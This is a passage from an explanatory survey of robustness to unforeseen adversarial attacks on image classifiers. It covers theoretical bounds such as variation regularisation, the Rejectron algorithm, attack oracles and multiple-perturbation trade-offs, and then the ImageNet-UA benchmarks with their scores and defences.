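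The first bracket is the sample part, which arises because the developer has only a limited number of examples. Earlier theorems bound it. The threat-model part, in the second bracket, comes from preparing for the wrong attacker, and more examples do not necessarily reduce it.

To bound the threat-model part, Dai and colleagues treat the classifier as two stages. A feature extractor $h$ turns the image into a list of numbers, and a final classifier $g$ turns those numbers into an answer. The variation of $h$ is how far an attacker can move the features, averaged over inputs:

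$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert_2\right]$$

Suppose that a change in the features alters the output of $g$ by at most $\sigma$ times its size, and that a change in the output alters the loss by at most $\rho$ times its size. Then

$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\leq\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

The proof compares the worst version of an image in $T(x)$ with the worst in $S(x)$. Their losses differ by at most $\rho\sigma$ times the distance between their features. Because $T(x)$ contains $S(x)$, both versions lie in $T(x)$, and this distance is at most the largest feature distance between any two versions in $T(x)$. Averaging that largest distance over inputs gives the variation.

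The right-hand side no longer includes the training set $S$, which makes the bound loose. If $T$ and $S$ were identical, the true gap would be zero but the bound would usually be positive. Dai and colleagues also prove a tighter version, which uses the distance from each point of $T(x)$ to the nearest point of $S(x)$ in feature space and is zero when $T$ and $S$ are identical.

Neither version helps the developer directly, because computing the variation over $T$ means searching a set that the developer doesn't have. Dai and colleagues bridge the gap with an expansion function $s$, an increasing function with $s(0)=0$ that satisfies

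$$V(h,T)\leq s\left(V(h,S)\right)$$

for every feature extractor the developer might use. If such a function exists, lowering the variation over the known set also lowers the bound for the unknown one, even if nobody knows what $s$ is.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a finite $s$ exists, which can fail. If the developer trains only on unaltered images, $S(x)$ contains a single point and the variation over $S$ is zero for every feature extractor. The variation over $T$ can still be large, so no expansion function exists. Dai and colleagues prove that an expansion function exists between Lp attacks for linear feature extractors that don't stretch some directions vastly more than others. Its guarantee can be weak. When an L-infinity limit doubles on images of 3,072 numbers, the function they derive multiplies the variation by at least 110. They have no such proof for neural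 networks, but they measured 315 saved versions of networks during training and found that a straight line with a fairly small slope lay above all the points. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the same holds for other networks or attacks.

The bound suggested a change to adversarial training. Variation regularisation adds a penalty for features that move within the training set:

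$$\min_{g,h}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)}\ell\left(g(h(x')),y_i\right)+\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x'')\rVert_2\right]$$

A larger $\lambda$ increases the penalty. The table gives results for one network design on CIFAR-10. The spatial attack bends the image slightly. The last column counts an image only if the network classified it correctly under every attack, including one that changes colours.

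| Training | Unattacked | Training attack | L-infinity, 12/255 | L2, 1.0 | Spatial | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 82.83% | 47.47% | 28.09% | 24.94% | 4.38% | 2.48% |
| L-infinity with penalty | 72.91% | 48.84% | 33.69% | 24.38% | 18.62% | 12.59% |
| L2, 0.5 | 88.49% | 66.65% | 6.44% | 34.72% | 0.76% | 0.33% |
| L2 with penalty | 85.21% | 67.38% | 13.43% | 40.74% | 34.40% | 11.77% |

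The penalty helped most against the spatial attack, which is the least like the training attacks. It lowered the L-infinity model's ordinary accuracy by about 10 points, and both models still failed on more than 87% of images when the attacker could choose among all the attacks. Dai and colleagues also added the penalty to perceptual adversarial training, which limits changes by an estimate of how different two images look to people. With the wider of two training limits, accuracy against the strongest perceptual attack rose from 9.8% to 30.8%, and ordinary accuracy did not fall.

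The bound was a poor forecast of the measured loss. For the L-infinity model without the penalty, it predicted a loss of 12.85 when the distortion size doubled, but the measured loss was 2.44. For both L2 models, the measured loss at twice the distortion size was higher than the prediction (1.93 against 1.91 without the penalty, and 1.51 against 1.16 with it). A valid upper bound can't be exceeded, so at least one of the estimates behind the prediction must have been too low. The researchers had estimated the expansion function from a sample of networks and the variation by a gradient search, which can miss the maximum.

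### Arbitrary inputs, with permission to abstain

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) drops the perturbation set and lets the attacker submit any input. An attacker could defeat any imperfect classifier that always answers by repeatedly submitting one input it gets wrong, so the paper's classifier may abstain. It also receives the test inputs, without labels, before selecting which to answer.

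A one-dimensional example shows why it needs both. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for numbers inside some unknown interval and "no" outside it. The training examples are "no" at 1, "yes" at 4 and 6, and "no" at 9. The ends of the interval must lie between 1 and 4 and between 6 and 9, so a classifier that abstains in those two gaps cannot make a mistake. Now suppose every training answer was "no". The interval could be in any gap between training points, so without more information the classifier would have to abstain almost everywhere. If it is also given the test inputs, it can abstain only in gaps that contain more than, say, five of them and answer "no" elsewhere. The interval fits inside a single gap, so at most five answers are wrong.

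Goldwasser and colleagues call the general goal PQ learning. Training inputs come from a distribution $P$ and test inputs from any distribution $Q$. The correct labels come from a function $f$ in a known class $C$ of classifiers, and $f$ doesn't change between training and testing. The learner produces a classifier $h$ and a region $R$ in which it answers. For a target rate $\tau$ and a permitted failure probability $\delta$, it must satisfy

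$$\Pr\left[\Pr_{x\sim P}(x\notin R)+\Pr_{x\sim Q}\left(x\in R,\;h(x)\neq f(x)\right)\leq\tau\right]\geq 1-\delta$$

The first term is the rate of abstention on ordinary inputs, and the second is the rate of wrong answers on the attacker's inputs. The definition sets no limit on abstention under $Q$, because if all the test inputs are unlike anything in training, it may be right to abstain on all of them. The abstention rate on $Q$ is at most the rate on $P$ plus the share of inputs one would have to change to turn $P$ into $Q$.

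Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train $h$ on the labelled examples. Since $f$ is in the class, some classifier fits them all, and $h$ makes no training errors.
2. Search the class for a classifier $c$ that agrees with $h$ on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the still-answered test inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share $\tau$ of the test inputs, abstain from now on wherever $c$ and $h$ differ, and return to step 2.
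4. Otherwise stop, and answer with $h$ on everything that remains.

The search in step 2 reuses the ordinary training program. The algorithm gives the program the training examples with the labels from $h$, each repeated $n+1$ times, and the test inputs with the opposite labels, each once. Because of the repetition, disagreeing with $h$ on one training example adds more error than agreeing with $h$ on every test input.

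Few answers are wrong because $f$ is itself a candidate for $c$. It agrees with $h$ on the training data and disagrees with $h$ exactly where $h$ is wrong. If more than a share $\tau$ of the test inputs still got wrong answers, the search would have found $f$ or a candidate that disagreed with $h$ even more, and the algorithm would not have stopped. Each round removes more than a share $\tau$ of the test inputs, so there are fewer than $1/\tau$ rounds. The algorithm never abstains on a training example, so it rarely abstains on unmodified test inputs, which come from the same distribution as the training examples.

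How rarely depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible combination. With $n$ training and $n$ test inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of wrong answers and the share of ordinary inputs on which the classifier abstains are both at most

$$\tau=\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n}+\frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

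For a class of VC dimension 10 and 100,000 inputs of each kind, this is about 6%. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the training data, the true function, the classifier $h$ and the algorithm's code, and can replace any number of the test inputs. Such an attacker can't cause many abstentions on other people's unmodified inputs, but can still make the system abstain on the attacker's own.

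The rate shrinks with the square root of $d/n$, more slowly than in ordinary learning, where it shrinks roughly in proportion to $d/n$. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in general and that achieving this rate requires large numbers of both training and test inputs. If noise makes even the best classifier in the class err on 1% of inputs, no method can guarantee that wrong answers and abstentions both stay below about 3.5%.

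Seeing the test inputs in advance is hard for a system that must answer at once. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a filter for offensive images could run daily and flag suspicious groups afterwards. In their experiment, half the test set for a classifier of eight handwritten letters consisted of 3,000 near-copies of one misclassified example per letter. They used a one-round version of the algorithm, which in practice trained a second model to tell training inputs from test inputs. With a suitable threshold, it made few errors and rarely abstained on ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, an abstaining network that doesn't look at the test set, misclassified the copies. But the experiment is a weak test of the theory, because thousands of near-identical letters are easy to spot and the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the one-round version.

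### An attack program that the developer can query

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) requires the classifier to answer every time. It again uses a perturbation set $U(x)$, but the learning program isn't given its contents. Instead, the program can submit a classifier and a labelled example to a perfect attack oracle, which either returns a permitted version of the example that the classifier gets wrong or confirms that there is none.

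Their simplest algorithm, CycleRobust, uses an online learner, a program that receives examples one at a time and revises its classifier after each mistake. CycleRobust gives the oracle the current classifier and each training example in turn. Whenever the oracle returns a damaging version of the example, the online learner revises its classifier using that version and its correct label. The algorithm stops after a full pass through the training data in which the oracle finds no damaging version.

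The cost depends on the Littlestone dimension of the class $H$ of classifiers, written $\mathrm{lit}(H)$. This is the number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best online learner while some classifier in $H$ still fits every answer. Assume that some classifier in $H$ resists every change in $U$. Then CycleRobust reaches a worst-case error of at most $\tau$, with probability $1-\delta$, using

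$$m=O\left(\frac{\mathrm{lit}(H)+\log(1/\delta)}{\tau}\right)\text{ examples and about }m\cdot\mathrm{lit}(H)\text{ queries}$$

Every damaging version the oracle returns is a mistake by the online learner. If the Littlestone dimension is 20, the oracle can return at most 20 such versions, and the algorithm finishes within 21 passes. The final classifier depends only on those versions, so the other training examples serve almost as a fresh test set, on which it makes no errors.

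A finite Littlestone dimension is necessary as well as sufficient, which excludes some very simple classes. One example is the class of rules that label numbers "yes" up to a cut-off, with $n$ possible cut-offs. Ordinary learning needs only a few examples, because the VC dimension is 1 however large $n$ is. Against an unknown perturbation set, the number of queries needed grows in proportion to $\log n$, even for a learner that knows the data distribution exactly. If the cut-off can be any real number, no fixed number of queries is enough for every perturbation set. *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (2020), an earlier paper by the same researchers, shows that if an ordinary learner replaces the online one, the method may need as many queries as an input has permitted versions, which for an image is far more than any computer could make.

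These proofs depend mainly on the assumption of a perfect oracle. The people who build the oracle have to write the perturbation set into it, so they must know the set even though the learning program isn't given it. Even for simple sets, as Montasser and colleagues point out, it is generally infeasible for the oracle to certify that no damaging version of an input exists. For a set such as "images that people can't tell apart", nobody could write a perfect oracle.

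A guarantee can still be proved when an ordinary attack program such as PGD replaces the oracle, but it covers only that program. A classifier that has resisted enough of the program's attacks will probably resist its future attacks, provided the program doesn't change. A stronger search of the same perturbation set may still break the classifier.

Their result for a live attacker is more general. The attacker knows the current classifier and tries to break it. After each success, the developer sees the damaging input and its correct label and updates the classifier. The number of successful attacks is at most $\mathrm{lit}(H)$ for any perturbation set and any attacker, including one who invents new methods along the way. The proof takes one line, because each success is again a mistake by the online learner. The bound requires the developer to notice every success and the class to contain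 a classifier that resists everything the attacker will ever do. It does not limit how much damage each success causes.

### When resistance to one attack excludes resistance to another

A developer who has an oracle for each of several perturbation sets can build an oracle for their union by calling each one in turn. This helps only if some classifier can resist all the attacks. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) gives an example in which no classifier can do so.

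The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Each input has one strong clue and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_0=\begin{cases}y&\text{with probability }p\\-y&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal{N}(y\eta,1),\quad\eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a constant. A single weak clue is almost useless because its average, $\eta$ or $-\eta$, is tiny compared with its random spread, but the sum of thousands of them predicts the label well.

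One attacker has an L-infinity limit of $2\eta$, so it can shift every weak clue by $2\eta$. This changes each weak clue's average from $\eta$ to $-\eta$, making the weak clues look exactly as they would for the opposite label, but hardly moves the strong clue. The other attacker has an L1 limit of 2, which means the sizes of all its changes can add up to at most 2. That is enough to turn the strong clue from $+1$ to $-1$ but far too little to affect thousands of weak clues.

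Consider an input whose strong clue points to $+1$ and whose weak clues point to $-1$. It could be a $+1$ input after the L-infinity attack or a $-1$ input after the L1 attack, and the two cases look exactly alike. Let $a$ be the probability that a classifier answers $+1$ on such inputs, and let $b$ be the probability that it answers $+1$ when the strong clue points to $-1$ and the weak clues to $+1$. Its accuracy under the two attacks is

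$$\mathrm{Acc}_\infty=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(a+1-b\right),\qquad\mathrm{Acc}_1=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(b+1-a\right)$$

The two add up to 1. Other attacks within the same limits may do more damage, so mean worst-case accuracy is at most 50%. A classifier can reach 50% by always answering $+1$.

With 10,000 weak clues, $\alpha=2$ and a strong clue that is right 95% of the time, the L-infinity attacker changes each number by at most 0.04. A classifier that reads only the strong clue is 95% accurate under this attack, and one that adds up the weak clues is about 97.6% accurate under the L1 attack. Each attack is easy to resist alone, but no classifier resists both. The construction depends on each kind of clue being fragile under a different attack, and on there being no third kind that survives both.

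Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for L-infinity changes combined with small rotations and shifts. They arrange the clues in a grid, so that moving the image hides the strong clue among the weak ones. With 49 possible positions for the strong clue and at least 200 weak clues, a separate classifier for each attack can keep its error below 10%, but any single classifier has a mean error of at least about 42.5%.

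Tramèr and Boneh say that these distributions are much simpler than real data. People recognise photographs despite slight rotation or faint noise, so some way of resisting both must exist for ordinary images. The conflict they measured in trained networks was milder than the one they proved. On CIFAR-10, models trained separately against each attack had an accuracy of 71.0% under an L-infinity attack and 66.2% under an L1 attack. A single model trained on the worse of the two attacks for each image got 61.1% when the attacker could choose between them, about 5 points below the best result that could be expected.

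Results were worse on handwritten digits, where one model trained against L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks had only about 50% accuracy against all three. Part of the reason resembles the construction. Networks trained against L-infinity changes of up to 0.3 had learned to ignore any brightness below 0.3. This defeats an attacker who changes every pixel a little, but an L1 attacker can push a few pixels past the threshold. The threshold also flattened the gradient, so PGD overestimated the networks' resistance to L1 and L2 attacks, and only gradient-free searches revealed the weakness.

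A model that resists each attack separately may still fail against a mixture of them. When Tramèr and Boneh combined a smaller rotation with a smaller L-infinity change, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6% on digits and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. A perturbation set that lists known attacks omits such mixtures unless someone adds them.

Letting the classifier abstain would remove much of the difficulty in the construction. With the numbers above, a classifier that abstained whenever the strong clue and the sum of the weak ones disagreed would give wrong answers at most 5% of the time under either attack. It would abstain on about 7% of unattacked inputs but on almost all attacked ones, so under attack it would be useless to anyone who needs an answer.

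### From the theorems to deep networks

Each positive result requires information about the attacker, and one also requires abstention. Dai and colleagues assume a known relation between the training attack and the real one. Montasser and colleagues need an oracle, or an attacker whose successes the developer can observe. Goldwasser and colleagues need the attacker's inputs in advance and a classifier that may abstain on them. Tramèr and Boneh's construction shows why some such requirement is unavoidable. When two possible attackers can produce identical inputs with opposite labels, a classifier that must answer and can't tell which attacker it faces will be wrong about one of them.

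The classes of classifier in these theorems are also far simpler than deep networks. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. With that many training and test inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues' limit on errors reaches 100%, and so guarantees nothing, once the VC dimension passes about 1,500. Image classifiers commonly have millions of parameters, and the VC dimension of a network generally grows at least as fast as their number. CycleRobust's guarantee requires even more data. A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each has a Littlestone dimension of at most 32 million, and at that size the theorem would require billions of examples to guarantee a 1% error. Deep networks often do much better on new data than such bounds predict, so the algorithms might work in practice, but the theorems don't guarantee it. Montasser and colleagues describe their methods as "perhaps not easily implementable"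 at this stage.

The proofs for Rejectron also assume that training finds the best classifier in the class. Developers train deep networks by gradient descent, which doesn't guarantee this. If Rejectron's search misses a classifier that disagrees with $h$ on many test inputs, the algorithm stops too early and keeps answering inputs it should have declined. The variation bound doesn't require perfect training and applies to deep networks as they are, but nobody has proved that the expansion function it relies on exists for them.

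## ImageNet-UA: testing image classifiers on attacks they were not trained against

Researchers have no useful guarantee for deep networks, so they estimate resistance to unknown attacks by testing models on attacks that developers kept out of training. The ImageNet-UA benchmark does this with photographs. Its two versions, from 2019 and 2023, use different attacks and scores, so their numbers aren't comparable.

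Kang, Sun and colleagues presented the first version of ImageNet-UA in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019). They call an attack unforeseen if the designer of the defence doesn't know about it and people would still give the altered image its original label. In their example, advertisers alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads.

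### Scoring a model against a specialist

The 2019 test uses 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and six held-out attacks. The JPEG attack alters the numbers that the JPEG file format uses to store a picture. Fog and Snow add simulated weather to the image, Gabor covers it with a striped noise pattern, and Elastic warps it. The sixth is an L1 attack. Developers may train on any other attack, including L-infinity and L2.

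To allow for differences in the strength of the attacks, Kang and colleagues compare each model with specialists that trained against the test attack itself. Adversarial Training Accuracy, $\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon)$, is the best accuracy that any of these specialists reached against attack $A$ at distortion size $\varepsilon$. The score for one attack, called UAR, adds up a model's accuracy at six distortion sizes and divides by the specialists' total:

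$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(f,A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

The overall score, mUAR, is the mean over the six held-out attacks:

$$\mathrm{mUAR}=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{A}\mathrm{UAR}(A)$$

UAR is an early form of the competitiveness ratio. According to OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), a score near 100 means the model does about as well as a defence built with prior knowledge of the attack.

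A model can have a high UAR and still fail completely at some distortion sizes. For Elastic, the specialists' accuracies from the smallest size to the largest were 85.9, 83.2, 78.1, 75.6, 57.0 and 22.5, which add up to 402.3. Suppose a model matches the specialists at the four smallest sizes and gets every image wrong at the two largest. Its accuracies add up to 322.8, so its UAR is 80.2. For JPEG, even the best specialist reached only 1.1% at the largest size, so a model that fails completely at that size loses about 0.3 points of UAR.

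Kang and colleagues set the smallest size so that a specialist under attack is nearly as accurate as an ordinary network on unattacked images. At the largest, the specialist's accuracy falls below 25% or the pictures begin to confuse people. From this range they picked the six sizes whose ATA values came closest to those of the L-infinity attack. The match is imperfect, since the specialists' accuracy at the largest size was 64.7% for Fog and 1.1% for JPEG. Testing only a narrow range of sizes can mislead. One L2-trained network seemed to resist Elastic well at small sizes but was weak at larger ones.

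### Heavier L-infinity training

Kang and colleagues trained 48 models and tested them against eight attacks, the six held-out ones plus L-infinity and L2. The table shows some of the results for ResNet-50, a standard network design. Training sizes are in brightness steps out of 255.

| Training | Accuracy on unattacked images | UAR for L-infinity | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
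| L-infinity, 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity, 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, 2400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L2, 4800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 50.5 |

As the size of the L-infinity attacks used in training rose from 4 to 32, the L-infinity score rose from 72.1 to 88.1, while mUAR fell from 42.3 to 31.8. A developer who tested only with L-infinity attacks would have preferred the models trained on larger attacks, although they did worse on average across almost all the other attacks.

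The heavier training lowered accuracy on unattacked images by 13 points, which could explain some of the fall in mUAR but is unlikely to be the main reason. The L2 model trained at 4800 was even less accurate on those images, yet its mUAR was 50.5. Kang and colleagues think heavy training fits the network too closely to L-infinity changes.

L2 training improved resistance to every held-out attack except Fog. The gain against L1 is less impressive because L1 is closely related to L2, but Elastic, Snow and Gabor look nothing like L2 changes. Training on L-infinity and L2 together took twice the computation and raised mUAR only from 50.7 to 50.9. Models trained against the same attack they were tested on scored above 80, and often above 90, far ahead of even the best general defence.

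Some methods raised mUAR without adversarial training. AugMix, which trains a network on random mixtures of altered copies of each picture, raised a ResNet-50's mUAR from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its ordinary accuracy. Training a larger network on about a billion additional images raised its mUAR only from 13.4 to 19.0.

All of these scores are also upper limits because the 2019 attacks were targeted, meaning that each search aimed for one randomly chosen wrong label. An attacker who accepts any wrong label has an easier task.

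### How the 2023 attacks work

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rewrote *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* in 2023 and rebuilt its benchmark. They also circulated the work as *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks* (2023). The new benchmark covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes and has nineteen attacks, none of which is an Lp attack on the pixels. CIFAR-10-UA is a smaller version that takes less computing time.

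Each of the nineteen attacks has a set of hidden variables $\delta$, which are numbers that control a distortion, and a function $A$ that draws the distorted picture $A(x,\delta)$. The limit on distortion size applies to the hidden variables:

$$S_{A,\varepsilon}(x)=\{A(x,\delta) : \lVert\delta\rVert_p\leq\varepsilon\}$$

Here $p$ is 2 or infinity, depending on the attack. The function has to be differentiable so that a tester can calculate how a slight change in any hidden variable would alter the picture and therefore the classifier's loss. PGD can then search over the hidden variables the way it searches over pixels in an Lp attack.

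The attack called Wood overlays the photograph with a pattern of rings, like the grain of a sawn tree trunk. The pattern comes from the formula

$$F(u,v)=\sin\left(\sqrt{u^2+v^2}\right)$$

where $u$ and $v$ are horizontal and vertical positions. The square root is the distance from the centre, so the pattern rises and falls in circles. The hidden variables alter the positions that go into the formula, which bends the rings. The search starts from random values and takes 80 steps. At each step it moves every variable by 0.005 in the direction that raises the loss, and it brings back any variable that has gone beyond the limit of 0.05. The final picture still shows the panda behind some wavy rings, but the waves are the ones that the search found most likely to mislead this particular classifier.

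The search strengthens some attacks much more than others. In a comparison on 1,000 images, a ResNet-50 labelled 74.8% correctly with random snowflakes drawn on them, about the same as without snow, and 3.1% after the search had adjusted the snowflakes. Kaleidoscope, which covers the picture with coloured polygons, reduced the network's accuracy to 6.3% with random settings and 4.3% after the search. The search made far more difference to Kaleidoscope against a small ConvNeXt-V2, a newer kind of network, whose accuracy was 60.7% with random polygons and 3.5% with optimised ones.

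Optimising the distortion settings can also change which defence looks best. With random settings, a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix had a mean accuracy of 59.1% and an L2-trained one had 43.2%. With optimised settings, the figures were 3.5% and 13.9%. Testing only with random distortions would therefore favour the network that does much worse against an attacker. Random search was also much weaker than gradient search in another experiment, where 1,000 random attempts per image left mean accuracy at 74.1% and gradient search reduced it to 7.2%.

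### The score and the rules

Eight of the nineteen attacks form the core of the test. Kaufmann and colleagues selected them for variety and for their effect on both small and large models. The other eleven, which include blur, whirlpools and grey prison bars, are for tuning defences and for more thorough evaluation. Each attack comes in three distortion levels. For Wood the limits are 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1. The main score, UA2, is the mean accuracy under the eight core attacks at the medium level:

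$$\mathrm{UA2}(f)=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{A}\mathrm{Acc}(f,A,\varepsilon_A)$$

UA2 no longer divides by a specialist's accuracy, so nobody has to train a specialist for each new attack. But readers can no longer tell from a low score on one attack whether another defence could have done better.

The classifiers' errors would mean little if the distortions made the pictures unrecognizable to people. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore paid people to label attacked images and took the majority vote of four raters for each image.

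| Attack | What it does to the picture | Correctly labelled by people |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 95.4% |
| JPEG | Alters the compressed form of the picture | 93.4% |
| Gabor | Adds striped noise | 93.4% |
| Kaleidoscope | Overlays coloured polygons | 93.0% |
| Pixel | Merges small areas into coarse blocks | 92.6% |
| Elastic | Warps the picture | 92.0% |
| Wood | Overlays wavy rings | 91.4% |
| Snow | Adds snowflakes | 90.0% |
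| Glitch | Greys the picture and shifts colours in horizontal bars | 80.2% |

On average, people labelled about 91% of the attacked images correctly, but they judged 16% of the Glitch images too corrupted or ambiguous to label. Their task was also easier than the classifier's, because they chose from a short list and were told that one of the labels was right. Even so, the results make it hard to attribute low classifier scores to unrecognisable images, at least for the other seven attacks.

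UA2 measures accuracy against attackers who have full access to the model. Attackers without that access would do much less damage. When Kaufmann and colleagues built attacked images against one small network and tested a network of a different design on them, the second network's mean accuracy was 67.3%, compared with 74.7% for random versions of the same distortions.

Defenders must let the attacker compute gradients, which excludes defences that merely make the search harder. They also must not use the eight core attacks to build the defence. A tester can check the first requirement by examining the model, but has to trust the defender about the second.

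### The 2023 scores

The table gives results for seven of the models that Kaufmann and colleagues tested. The L-infinity column shows accuracy under PGD with a limit of 4/255, and the last column shows the lowest accuracy under any of the eight core attacks.

| Model | Unattacked | L-infinity | UA2 | Lowest of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6 | 0.0 |
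| ResNet-50, L-infinity training | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50, L2 training | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9 | 0.3 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2 | 0.0 |
| ConvNeXt-base, L-infinity training | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3 | 2.5 |
| ViT-base, L-infinity training | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8 | 8.1 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7 | 14.2 |

ConvNeXt and ViT are newer network designs than ResNet-50. DINOv2, a large ViT first trained on unlabelled images, had the highest score, 27.7, but still misclassified more than 70% of the attacked images on average.

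ConvNeXt-V2-large had no resistance to L-infinity attacks but scored 19.2, nearly twice as high as the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that a model doesn't need Lp robustness to do well on unforeseen attacks, and that ordinary progress in computer vision has helped. Their most controlled comparison is between two generations of ConvNeXt at the same size. The second generation, which added pretraining on unlabelled images and a new type of layer, scored 19.1, compared with 10.6 for the first.

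DINOv2's lead is less certain than it appears in the table. Its accuracy of 15.3% under L-infinity attacks was unusual for a model without adversarial training, so Kaufmann and colleagues repeated the test with attacks from AutoAttack. One of them reduced the accuracy to 0.8%, and two together reduced it to 0.0%. The same two attacks only lowered the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 from 38.9% to 33.8%. PGD had evidently missed many successful attacks on DINOv2. The eight core attacks also rely on PGD, so a better search might lower DINOv2's UA2 as well. One reason to suspect this is that DINOv2 kept 14.3% accuracy against the JPEG attack, while ConvNeXt-V2-large and two other modern networks without adversarial training had 0.0%.

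### What the mean depends on

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as a stronger baseline than L-infinity training because a ResNet-50 scored 13.9 with L2 training and 10.0 with L-infinity training. Repeating the attacks from other random starting points changed the scores of two ResNet-50 models by about 0.1 points or less, so the choice of starting points doesn't explain the difference. The results for individual attacks are more complicated.

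| Attack | L-infinity training | L2 training |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 6.9% | 39.7% |
| Wood | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Snow | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Glitch | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| Elastic | 11.8% | 11.9% |
| Pixel | 5.2% | 9.7% |
| Gabor | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.7% | 0.3% |

For the L2-trained network, UA2 is

$$\frac{39.7+19.4+15.4+12.2+11.9+9.7+2.5+0.3}{8}=\frac{111.1}{8}\approx 13.9$$

Each network does better on four of the attacks, and nearly all of the difference in UA2 comes from JPEG. Without JPEG, the two are practically tied, with an average of 10.2 for the L2-trained network and 10.4 for the L-infinity-trained one. Ranking them by their lowest score also reverses the UA2 order, with 0.3 for the L2-trained network and 0.7 for the L-infinity-trained one. Both of these scores come from Kaleidoscope, an attack that uses coloured polygons, and both are too low to be reassuring.

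The CIFAR-10-UA results don't consistently favour either L2 or L-infinity training. In one comparison, L2 training scored 45.8 and L-infinity training 41.5. With a thousand times as much training data, produced by an image generator, L2 training scored 51.2 and L-infinity training 51.5. In another comparison, with a larger L2 limit, the scores were 21.4 for L2 training and 39.8 for L-infinity training. The 2019 results are stronger evidence for L2 training, whose best mUAR was about 8 points higher.

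Which model leads the ImageNet table also depends on a single attack. DINOv2 scored 46.2 against Kaleidoscope, while the ViT-base adversarially trained against L-infinity attacks scored 8.1. Without Kaleidoscope, ViT-base would have come first, with an average of 28.3 to DINOv2's 25.1. If JPEG had been left out instead, DINOv2 would have led by more than 7 points. Kaufmann and colleagues had reasons for choosing these eight attacks, but nobody knows how often real attackers would use similar ones.

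UA2 is therefore a poor estimate of worst-case accuracy. An attacker who always used the most effective of the eight attacks would reduce DINOv2's accuracy to 14.2%. If the attacker could choose a different attack for each image, accuracy could be even lower.

### Defences built for unforeseen attacks

Kaufmann and colleagues also tested several defences designed to resist more than one kind of attack. They ran the PixMix comparison on CIFAR-10-UA and the perceptual comparison on 100 ImageNet classes, so the scores in the two halves of the table aren't comparable.

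| Test | Training | Unattacked | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-UA | L-infinity, 4/255 | 89.3% | 37.3 |
| CIFAR-10-UA | L-infinity, 4/255, with PixMix | 91.4% | 45.1 |
| CIFAR-10-UA | L-infinity, 8/255 | 84.3% | 41.4 |
| CIFAR-10-UA | L-infinity, 8/255, with PixMix | 87.1% | 47.4 |
| 100 ImageNet classes | L2 | 71.6% | 25.0 |
| 100 ImageNet classes | Perceptual adversarial training | 75.0% | 26.2 |
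| 100 ImageNet classes | Perceptual, with variation regularisation | 69.4% | 29.5 |

PixMix blends the training images with complex patterns such as fractals. A smaller network trained with PixMix alone scored only 15.0. Adding PixMix to L-infinity training raised the score by 6 to 8 points and also improved accuracy on ordinary images. This is the most attractive result of the group because protection against unforeseen attacks usually lowers accuracy. *Position* (2024), a paper on resilience against adversarial examples, lists that loss of accuracy as an open problem and cites a CIFAR-10 defence with only 69.95% accuracy on unattacked images. PixMix reduced the loss but did not remove it, since the networks that combined it with adversarial training were still 4 to 8 points less accurate on ordinary images than the one trained with PixMix alone.

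Perceptual adversarial training was only slightly better than L2 training on the held-out attacks, but it kept more ordinary accuracy. Variation regularisation, which penalises features that move under attack, added another 3.3 points but lowered ordinary accuracy by 5.6 points. The theorem behind the penalty doesn't cover the eight core attacks, because they don't include every change the training attacker could make. The gain is therefore evidence, separate from the theorem, that the penalty helps.

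Meta Noise Generation, which learns what noise to add during training, scored 51.1 on CIFAR-10-UA, while the best Lp-trained network in the same comparison scored 39.8. The method was designed to resist several Lp attacks together, but it also helped against quite different distortions.

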